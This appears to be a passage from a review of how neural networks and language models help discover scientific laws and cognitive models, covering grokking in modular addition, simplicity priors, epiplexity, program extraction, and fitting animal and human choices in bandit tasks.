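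These studies also used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the built-in laws. The real solar system contains moons that orbit planets and planets that disturb one another. Exact ellipses can't account for these motions, but the planets simulated by Vafa and Liu followed exact ellipses. Richer data might have helped a transformer get closer to learning a force, although the poor result on pairs of similar bodies gives little reason to expect this.

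### Discovering laws by experiment

Recent benchmarks let language models experiment instead of only observing. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one of them, NewtonBench, in which a model chooses experiments to recover altered versions of known physical laws. NewtonBench has 324 tasks, and scoring depends mainly on whether the model's formula is equivalent to the hidden one.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with stranger laws, such as forces that reverse periodically or come from invisible particles. A language model places test particles, observes their paths and revises its hypothesis over several rounds, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass, the model must keep the program's error below 10% of the variation in the paths and score at least 0.9 for its explanation on a rubric written by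 experts.

In May 2026, the best of eleven models passed in about half of the worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the lowest forecasting error did not give the best explanations. It also improved less with more rounds of experiments, and Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to fit the data without revising the underlying explanation.

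## Modular addition: from memorised table to algorithm

A network that predicts orbits is trained on only a small sample of the possible solar systems. Modular addition is a much smaller problem, so researchers can check every answer. To add two numbers modulo 113, one divides their sum by 113 and keeps the remainder, so 60 + 70 = 130 becomes 17. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Small transformers can learn to do them all correctly, and several research groups have examined these networks' parameters to find out how.

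### The table and the rule

A table of all 12,769 answers is one way to store addition modulo 113. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits to store, and the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" takes only a few dozen bits in a compact programming language.

The rule's description is this short only if the learner already knows the order of the numbers. In these experiments each number is an arbitrary symbol, and specifying which symbol stands for which number takes log₂(113!), or another 612 bits. Even with those bits included, the rule is less than 1% as long as the table.

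Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks on a random 30% of the table, or about 3,830 sums. A network could memorise these answers, which would take about 26,000 bits, and give any answers to the other 8,900 or so sums. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, point out that memorising the table achieves no compression, because describing the model takes as many bits as it saves on the data. The rule and the memorised table are predictively equivalent on the training sums. Unlike the gearboxes, however, they differ on observations that require no intervention, namely the sums left out of training.

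### Late generalisation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered in *Grokking* that a network can first memorise its training data and learn the rule much later. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to approach perfect accuracy. The researchers called this delayed improvement *grokking*.

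The delay was long partly because training data were scarce. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training questions and on new ones rose more or less together. When Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations using 25–30% of the table, each 1% reduction in training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

*Weight decay*, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters towards zero during training, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other training methods tested. But the run that took a million steps used no weight decay, so some other bias must also have favoured the rule.

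Later researchers found grokking outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. They traced it to the overall size of a network's parameters. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same delay in generalisation in other learning methods whose search considers both error and complexity.

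### The algorithm in the parameters

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer. Its accuracy quickly reached 100% on the training sums and rose to nearly 100% on the remaining sums after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then worked out how the trained network adds.

The method resembles a clock face with 113 hours. The network first converts each number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the *frequency* k is a whole number. With k = 1, the number 60 corresponds to an angle of 191° and 70 to an angle of 223°. The network then combines the two numbers according to the trigonometric identities

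cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

In the example, the angles add up to 414°, which is the same direction as 54°, or hour 17. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 1, the wrong answers 16 and 18 score 0.998, so a small amount of noise could change the result. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6, because no wrong answer is close to the peak of all five waves at once.

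The first evidence for this algorithm was that regular waves appeared throughout the network. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. The waves could still have been a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also removed or replaced parts of the network. The network's loss before these changes was 0.00000024.

| Change to the finished network | Effect on the loss |
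|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas | Rises by 3% |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons that carry the five cosines and sines | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten combinations | Rises to 5.27, worse than random guessing |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also increased the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. This is much stronger evidence than a linear probe can provide, because it shows that the network depends on the waves and little else. In some tests the formulas performed better than the network, as Newton's formula did when it replaced the neural network in the model of the solar system.

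The same interventions showed what happened during training. Until about epoch 1,400, removing the five frequencies made no difference to performance on the training sums, so the network must have memorised the answers. From then until epoch 9,400, removing them hurt performance more and more, although the intact network's loss on both training and new sums hardly changed, so the algorithm was forming alongside the memorised answers. The network's performance on new sums improved suddenly only after the memorised part faded, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

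These measurements show that a sudden improvement can have gradual causes, but they rely on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies of the finished network before they could look for them in its earlier states. They also note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that they could not predict when the improvement would come.

### What favours the rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change to competition between two *circuits*, or internal mechanisms, one that memorises and one that applies the rule. Both give correct answers to the training questions, but training also rewards confidence, which requires large scores and therefore large parameters. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared parameters. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large scores from small parameters. When both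 circuits are present, training with weight decay strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other.

On this account, grokking happens if the rule circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the rule circuit's efficiency stays the same. The rule circuit should therefore be the more efficient of the two only once the training set passes a critical size.

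Varma and colleagues derived some surprising predictions from this and confirmed them. They took networks that already answered every sum correctly and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorising and their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero, an effect the researchers called *ungrokking*. As predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 new networks ended up with middling accuracy, apparently because the two circuits were evenly matched.

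Efficiency in this sense differs from description length. A memorised table of D answers takes 6.8 × D bits, and the rule takes about 650 bits including the order of the symbols, so the rule becomes the shorter description at around 95 examples. The critical dataset size for the networks was somewhat below 1,500 examples. If it was anywhere near 1,500, the networks needed far more examples to learn the rule than a learner that chose the shorter description would.

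DeMoss and colleagues tried to measure the description length of the networks themselves. A network of this size has over 200,000 parameters, which take about seven million bits to store at ordinary precision, about 80 times as many as the full table. Most of these bits are noise from the random starting values and from training. To remove it, the researchers rounded the parameters and simplified the matrices that contain them, keeping the loss within a fixed distance of its original value. They then compressed the result with the standard program bzip2. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those compressed without the simplification.

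They applied it to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The measured complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell when they began to generalise. Networks trained without weight decay or any other penalty never generalised, and their complexity stayed high. Without the simplification, the measured complexity hardly changed, so the result depends on separating structure from noise, as Kolmogorov's structure function does in theory.

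DeMoss and colleagues also explain why weight decay is an imperfect way to reduce complexity. If a parameter ranges up to λ and its precision is δ, it can store log₂(λ/δ) bits. Halving λ removes one bit, but a network can still store information in the fine digits of its parameters. They therefore added noise to the parameters during training, which makes the fine digits useless, and penalised complicated matrices. Together with weight decay, this produced the most compressible networks.

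They suggest that the fall in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Their experiments show that the two occur together when training includes such penalties, but *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) has since shown that the penalties are unnecessary. When a network becomes very confident about its training data, rounding errors in the step that turns scores into probabilities can stop it from learning. With higher precision or a more stable version of this step, networks grokked without penalties, and their parameters didn't have to shrink. Varma and colleagues had already conceded that their explanation was incomplete, since Power's network grokked without weight decay. They suspected that the ordinary training procedure has its own bias towards efficient circuits.

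### Clocks and pizzas

A network that answers every sum correctly may still not use the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One kind used normal *attention*, the mechanism that controls how much a transformer takes from each input token, while the other always gave both numbers the same attention.

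Zhong and colleagues concluded that normal attention led to the angle-adding algorithm, which they called the *clock*. The networks with constant attention seemed to use a different method, the *pizza*, which averages the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 8 and 8 all add up to 4 modulo 12. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2 from the centre, and the midpoint of the third is at 8, directly opposite. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the line.

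This method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but these pairs have different sums. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. The researchers tested for both methods by measuring how each network responded to its inputs.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Normal attention |
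|---|---|---|
| How similarly the scores respond to changes in the two inputs (1 is identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| How little the correct answer's score depends on the gap between the inputs (1 is not at all) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when the network keeps only its three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

As Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced attention from normal to constant, networks switched from one pattern to the other, and wider networks switched earlier. Many networks used neither method. All of these networks answered new sums perfectly, but only 34% of those with one layer and about 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles.

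Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined groups of neurons instead of single ones, using trained networks that Zhong's group had published. Just after the attention step, the supposed clock network contained the same flat disc of midpoints as the pizza network. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

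McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a common template based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up this way, but each frequency in a network still favours a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the correct answer belongs to all the sets. About log n frequencies are enough for addition modulo n, and networks trained with many different values of n tended to use about that many.

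This revises part of the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found. Their interventions are still good evidence that the network relies on a few frequencies and uses cosines to score answers. However, the first layer of neurons seems to start from sums of waves for a and b rather than products, and later steps do the remaining computation. These networks may share a template, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured are real, so whether they all use one algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include in the definition of an algorithm.

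There is also more than one way to describe what the networks have learned about numbers. Power and colleagues note that addition modulo 96 and multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo 97 have the same table, apart from the names of the symbols. A network that fills in this table perfectly has therefore learned addition as much as multiplication, and only someone who knows what the symbols stand for can say which operation produced the data.

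### Whether networks have a simplicity prior

Grokking shows that training can lead a network to a short rule. Some researchers claim more generally that neural networks favour simple functions even before training. They test this by giving a network random parameters and recording which function it computes.

A single artificial neuron shows the effect. Suppose it has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if a weighted sum of them is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2^128 possible functions. If we picked one of these uniformly at random, the chance of getting the function that always outputs 0 would be about 3 × 10^−39. But the neuron computes this function whenever all seven weights are negative. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of that is 1 in 128. The chance is so much higher partly because one neuron can't compute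 most of the complicated functions.

Larger networks can compute many more functions but show a similar bias. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes experiments in which Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave deep networks random parameters and found a bias towards simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. They argued that this is why deep networks generalise well, since real data also tend to have simple descriptions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several ways of measuring the bias, partly to check that it isn't an artefact of one measure of complexity. All of them show a bias towards simple functions, including measures of how much a function's output changes when its inputs change and direct calculations for simplified networks.

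A bias towards simple functions has to be very strong to affect what a network learns. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a prior must at least halve the probability of each function per bit to stop complicated functions from dominating. The universal prior halves it. Random parameters resemble the coin tosses that generate the universal prior's programs, because many parameter settings give the same simple function. Some researchers therefore describe deep learning as a form of Solomonoff induction that needs little compute, in which training finds a function that fits the data and is probably simple.

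Goldblum and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why this might work on compressible data, which hardly count in the no-free-lunch average. They gave each hypothesis a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and derived a limit on its error on new data. In the version that DeMoss and colleagues use, with K converted from bits, the following inequality holds with probability 1 − δ after n random examples:

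error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K ln 2 + 2 ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

DeMoss and colleagues trained their addition networks on 20% of the table, or 2,554 sums. A 650-bit rule that fits all of these has an error of at most 30% on new sums, with 95% confidence. A memorised table of the same sums takes about 17,400 bits, which raises the limit to 154%, and a limit above 100% is uninformative. The limit was also above 100% for every network that DeMoss and colleagues measured, even after the network had learned the rule. The theory explains why a short program should generalise, but these networks were still far from short by the available measure.

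There is also evidence that the bias depends on the kind of network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that the bias breaks down for some activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their weighted sums) and some initial parameter settings, although people rarely use these in practice. McCracken and colleagues cite a more ordinary case, in which networks with one hidden layer that receive each number as a separate input learn every available frequency (56 for addition modulo 113). Networks that have more layers or can learn their own representation of the numbers use far fewer.

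A preference for short programs also fails to predict which tables a network will learn. Power's group tried a short formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and their networks never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. But the networks did learn an operation with a longer description, which divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even. The cubic formula may be more complicated than this operation for a transformer.

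This is the same problem as choosing a universal computer, except that a network's architecture and training procedure take the place of the computer. Sterkenburg's objection that every computable method approximates Solomonoff induction applies here too. Deep networks do seem to have a simplicity prior, but researchers have to find out by experiment what is simple for a particular network.

### Structure that a limited learner can extract

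A one-layer transformer also does a fixed amount of computation for each answer, while the programs in Solomonoff induction may run for any length of time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, adapt minimum description length to learners with limited computing power. They consider only programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

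|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that a learner can extract within the time limit. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random.

A secure random number generator shows why the time limit matters. Suppose it turns a secret 100-bit seed into a million bits. With unlimited time, a learner could try every seed, so the output contains little more than 100 bits of information. Within any practical time limit, the same output has almost a million bits of entropy and hardly any epiplexity. Sophistication, which is defined without a time limit, doesn't reflect this difference.

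Finzi and colleagues illustrate the measure using rows of 64 cells that are either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so specifying one takes only 8 bits. The researchers trained transformers to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the networks soon predicted perfectly, so the data had little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the data had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training and extracted a great deal of structure.

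Nobody can search all the programs that run within the time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. A rough estimate adds up how far the network's loss is above its final value at each step of training. If the loss never falls, or falls at once, the network has learned little information. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a second network through the same learning. The rough estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank data sets similarly.

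In another experiment with rule 54, one network predicted the final row in a single pass, and another could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the single-pass network gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity grew with more computing power. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning shortcuts, such as how certain moving patterns behave when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step network suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. This network had probably found the simple rule and was applying it 48 times.

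A time limit, like the speed prior, can therefore steer a learner away from a short but slow mechanism. The shortcuts may predict well and describe real regularities, but they wouldn't show what changing the rule for a single cell would do. Finzi and colleagues expect such a sudden drop to be uncommon with natural data, where more computing power usually reveals more structure.

Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. The researchers trained networks on records of chess games with either the moves or the final board first. Both versions contain the same information, but the board-first version is harder to predict, because the network has to infer how the game could have reached that board. This version also had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained on it solved chess puzzles as well as the others and were much better at judging which player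 was ahead.

The result suggests that a network can learn more from data that are harder to predict. In another comparison, web text had the highest epiplexity, ahead of chess games and small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a particular task.

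### From parameters to code

Nanda and colleagues needed weeks of manual analysis, which doesn't scale to many networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion of a trained network into a readable program. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating an internal memory. It first translates the memory into whole numbers, which turns the network into a machine with a finite number of states. It then uses symbolic regression to find logical or arithmetic formulas for how the state changes, and writes them as Python code.

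MIPS found correct programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, solved 30 by writing code directly, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. The comparison with GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest, but the difference in method still matters. Language models learn from code that people have written, while MIPS uses only what a network has learned from examples of the task, so it could in principle recover an algorithm that nobody has written down.

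Anyone can change a line of the extracted code and run it again, which is much harder to do with thousands of parameters. But the code is only as good as the network, and a faithful translation of a network that had memorised its training examples would be a long table in Python. MIPS also must be able to express a network's memory in whole numbers, whereas the networks for modular addition work with continuous waves. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) takes up the task of translating attention into code, a mechanism that the recurrent networks MIPS translates do not need.

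## Animal and human choices: from network to readable model

Researchers who examined networks trained on modular addition already knew the rule the networks had to learn, but nobody knows in advance what rule a monkey, a rat or a person follows when learning from rewards. Psychologists have proposed many candidate rules, but neural networks trained on recorded choices usually predict new choices better. Several groups now use these networks' predictions to guide the search for a better rule.

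### How much there is to explain

A common experiment is the *bandit task*, named after slot machines. The subject repeatedly chooses between options whose chances of reward may change without warning. In one version, one option gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, until the probabilities swap. A standard model of how animals learn such a task, *model-free reinforcement learning*, keeps a value for each option. After each choice, it moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the reward.

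When a model predicts a choice wrongly, the model may be incomplete or the animal may have behaved erratically. A flexible network helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose a psychologist's model assigns an average probability of 66% to the choices animals actually make, while a network assigns 70% to the same choices, which were not in its training data. The choices must then contain regularities that the psychologist's model fails to capture. The next step is to look for a short model that closes this four-point gap. The network's score is only a lower bound on what is predictable, because a network with too little training data also fails to capture some regularities.

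### Networks with one to four units

One way to get a readable model is to make the network very small. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted recurrent networks to eight datasets from six reward-learning tasks performed by monkeys, rats, mice and almost 4,000 people. Each unit holds one number that changes from trial to trial, as an option's value does in the standard model.

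In the animal tasks, the researchers compared these networks with more than 30 existing models. Each network predicted choices better than every existing model that had as many changing quantities as the network had units. Two units were enough for two of the tasks and four for a harder one, and larger networks did no better.

The preference for simplicity here limits how much the animal has to remember, but not how complicated the rule for updating its memory can be. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the existing models have between 2 and 10. The tiny network could therefore be more complicated than those models when measured by description length.

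Ji-An and colleagues tested their method on simulated animals that followed standard rules, so the correct answer was known. The networks predicted the simulated choices as well as the true rule did, and the best network had the right number of units. This is good evidence that the method can recover the size of an animal's memory, at least when its rule resembles the simulated ones.

With so few units, the researchers could plot how each combination of choice and reward changed the network's state. Suppose a monkey values option A at 0.8 and option B at 0.3, then repeatedly chooses A without being rewarded. In the standard model, A's value falls towards zero, so the monkey should come to prefer B. In the network fitted to one monkey, A's value drifted towards B's, which would leave the monkey indifferent. Ji-An and colleagues added this "drift-to-the-other" rule to the standard model. The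 new model predicted better than versions in which values drift to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network.

The networks also revealed a new pattern in a task where each choice usually leads to one state and occasionally to another. After a reward that followed the unusual outcome, the networks for several rats and mice moved towards indifference between the two options. None of the existing models had this feature. It was stronger in animals that performed the task better (a correlation of 0.62), which suggests that it reflects a real feature of how the animals learn.

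The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the existing models, but the people in these experiments completed only 150 to 200 each. The researchers therefore trained a large network on data from everyone, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large one. The best small networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot in the same way, so the researchers used linear equations to approximate how the state changed. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes a related method that aims to extract short equations automatically.

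### Programs written by a language model

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched for readable models directly. They adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and applied it to choices by three species. For each species, it found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing model.

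*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of search. The language model receives a description of the task, some earlier programs with their scores, and one program to improve. A separate procedure fits the new program's parameters to the data and scores its predictions, and programs with better scores are more likely to be chosen for further changes. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for complicated code, which they list as a change from Castro and colleagues' method. Castro and colleagues' programs were readable mainly because the language model wrote them in familiar code, often drawing on existing theories.

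*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) separated the search for accuracy from the search for simplicity. Its system, DataDIVER, first looks for the program that predicts best, regardless of length. The table shows how much these programs raised the average probability given to the actual choices, in percentage points, compared with the best handcrafted models and with recurrent networks.

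| Dataset | Compared with the handcrafted model | Compared with a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Human bandit | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rat bandit | +0.5 | No significant difference |
| Fly bandit | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Monkey bandit | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Rat two-step | +1.4 | +0.2 |

The programs did about as well as the networks overall. For the monkeys, the network did worse than even the handcrafted model, probably because there was less data. Its performance was therefore a poor estimate of how much of the monkeys' behaviour was predictable.

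However, the best programs were hardly readable. One tracked 20 quantities, and on average they were almost 13 times as complex as the handcrafted models. In the second stage, the language model simplified the programs while keeping their accuracy above a fixed minimum.

The measure of complexity was *Halstead effort*, an estimate of the work needed to understand a piece of code. It is the program's volume multiplied by its difficulty. Volume is the number of symbols in the program times the base-2 logarithm of the number of different symbols, which is the length in bits of a simple encoding of the program. Difficulty is half the number of different operators times the average number of times each variable or constant appears. For example, the line x = x + y has five symbols, four of them different, so its volume is 5 × 2 = 10 bits. Its difficulty is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so its effort is 10 × 1.5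 = 15.

Kasenberg and colleagues required the simplified programs to keep at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the original programs' improvement over the handcrafted model. With the 50% minimum, the simplified programs had about a tenth of the complexity of the originals and were simpler than the handcrafted models. Of the 58 programs from both stages, 54 still predicted significantly better than the handcrafted models.

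This preference for simplicity is stronger than MDL's. Raising the average probability from 60% to 61% over 100,000 choices saves about 2,400 bits, so under MDL, an addition to the program that produces this gain is worth including if it takes fewer bits than that to encode. With enough data, a program chosen by MDL would keep many details that make it hard to read. Kasenberg and colleagues chose their floors because people need to understand the result, and they acknowledge that no single trade-off suits every purpose.

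A similar system in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) builds simplicity into the search differently, by periodically removing redundant parameters from its programs.

### One rule, line by line

In the human bandit task, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points. The main parts of the rule that Kasenberg and colleagues assembled from the discovered programs are as follows:

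1. Set the value of the chosen key to the reward it just gave.
2. Move a running average of rewards part of the way towards this reward.
3. Move the values of the other three keys part of the way towards the running average.
4. Strengthen the habit of pressing the chosen key, and reset the habit for every other key to zero.
5. Make the next choice at random, favouring keys with high values and strong habits.

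Line 1 replaces the old value of a key with the last reward, as if the person remembered only the latest result, whereas in the standard model the value reflects many past rewards. The programs originally updated the value gradually, but when the researchers automatically removed parts of the code, they found that simple replacement was enough.

Lines 2 and 3 have an odd consequence. Suppose all values and the running average start at 50, and every gradual change covers half the distance. (These numbers are invented.) Someone presses the same key twice, and the values afterwards are:

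| Rewards | Standard model: this key | Standard model: other keys | Discovered rule: this key | Discovered rule: other keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, then 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 10, then 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Habits aside, the standard model predicts that a high reward two presses ago encourages the person to stay with the key. The discovered rule predicts that it encourages switching, because the reward raises the value of every key except the one whose value has been replaced. Kasenberg and colleagues found the pattern predicted by the discovered rule in the data. The latest reward made people more likely to repeat a choice, while rewards from two to ten presses earlier made them less likely to repeat it.

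Line 4, which comes from two of the programs, implies that pressing another key once erases even a long-standing habit. In the data, the chance of returning to a key after one press of another rose with the length of the earlier run up to about five presses, then fell. The handcrafted model predicts that the chance keeps rising. The observed pattern is weaker evidence for line 4 than it seems, because the researchers chose this version of the habit rule partly for reproducing that pattern.

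The recurrent network predicted these choices slightly better than the programs, but its memory was 16 unlabeled units. A psychologist can see from the rule which quantity changes at once and which changes gradually. The rule suggests that people rely on working memory for the key they have just pressed, and it led the researchers to look for a pattern nobody had thought to check. That pattern was already in the data, and a network could reproduce it without anyone noticing.

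Earlier models of monkeys' choices gave new pictures a bonus value, as if novelty were a form of reward. Eight of the nine programs discovered for monkeys instead kept a separate record of novelty, which faded at its own rate. If this is right, researchers should be able to find separate traces of novelty and reward in the brain.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to rock-paper-scissors, using 129,087 choices by 411 people and comparable games played by language models. The program modelling Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent's habits in more detail than the program modelling people, which may explain why Gemini won more often. Wang and colleagues caution that their programs may not match the actual causes of behaviour.

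### Learning from predictable errors

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) introduced another way to use the black-box predictor, *scientific regret minimisation*, in a case study of moral decisions. In 2021 Peterson and colleagues also used large experiments and machine learning to look for theories of risky choice.

Scientific regret minimisation improves a simple model by concentrating on choices that a black box predicts well and the simple model does not. A researcher looks for what these choices have in common, changes the simple model and repeats the comparison. Studying the simple model's worst errors is less useful because many of them are due to chance. Someone who prefers A nine times out of ten will sometimes choose B, and a good model should still predict A. The preference for simplicity comes from the researcher's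 judgement about what counts as an understandable change.

The method used to require a large dataset for each new experiment. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this requirement in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* by training one model on many experiments. They described 160 psychological experiments in words, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. The resulting model, Centaur, gave an average probability of about 64% to the responses of people outside its training data, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models. It predicted better than those models in all but one experiment.

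Binz and colleagues then used Centaur to study an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, ranked by reliability, had rated each product either 1 (positive) or 0. The original study considered three strategies, all of which add up the ratings with different weights:

| Strategy | Weights, from best expert to worst |
|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Weighted-additive | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
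| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

In take-the-best, each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones, so the best expert who distinguishes between the products determines which one scores higher. In each case, people are more likely to choose the product with the higher score, and a free parameter β controls how often they choose the other one.

Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. One of its explanations was that people count positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula that uses equal weighting when the counts differ and take-the-best when they are equal. The formula fitted better than the original three strategies, scoring 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion (lower is better), but Centaur still did better, at 72.5.

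They then inspected the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a better expert. The tie-breaking rule was therefore too strict. In the revised model, a parameter σ between 0 and 1 blends the two strategies:

score = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (equal-weighting score).

Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two worst experts like product B. Equal weighting gives A a score of 1 and B a 2, while take-the-best gives A a 1 and B a 0.375. The tie-breaking rule never reaches its second step here, so it favours B. With σ = 0.8, the blend gives A a 1 and B a 0.7, so it favours A. A psychologist can work out by hand the prediction that anyone with σ above about 0.62 should prefer A.

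The blend is a formula with only two parameters, yet it scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. But the researchers scored it on the same data that had prompted the change, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

Critics doubt whether models like Centaur advance understanding on their own. Kasenberg and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Centaur, argue that large models of this kind make prediction the main measure of success. They call the hope of extracting explanations from the models afterwards "somewhat speculative". *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in The Transmitter, warns that scientists could end up with a model as hard to understand as the brain.

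Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory and say that turning it into one is the next task. They answer such doubts with the product experiment, in which Centaur led to a formula that people can understand, and with a series of tests beyond ordinary prediction. In one test, Centaur predicted people's behaviour in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. The human participants had also predicted people better than the artificial player. These tests show that Centaur captures specifically human patterns, but not that it produces them in the way people do.

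### Different mechanisms, identical choices

The blend of two strategies also illustrates a more general problem, that different mechanisms can produce the same choice probabilities. Because both strategies are weighted sums, their blend is one too, with weights 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 when σ = 0.8. A person who used no heuristics and trusted the four experts in these proportions would make each choice with the same probability as a person who blended the two strategies.

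Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted-additive strategy. Their comparison is evidence against weighted addition with the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but not against weighted addition in general, because the two accounts of how people think make the same predictions.

McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that this situation is normal when scientists use machine learning to look for mechanisms. Scientists usually observe only indirect signs of the mechanism, such as choices. If two mechanisms that fit these signs give different answers to a question, any method that relies on the data alone must be wrong at least half the time for one of the mechanisms.

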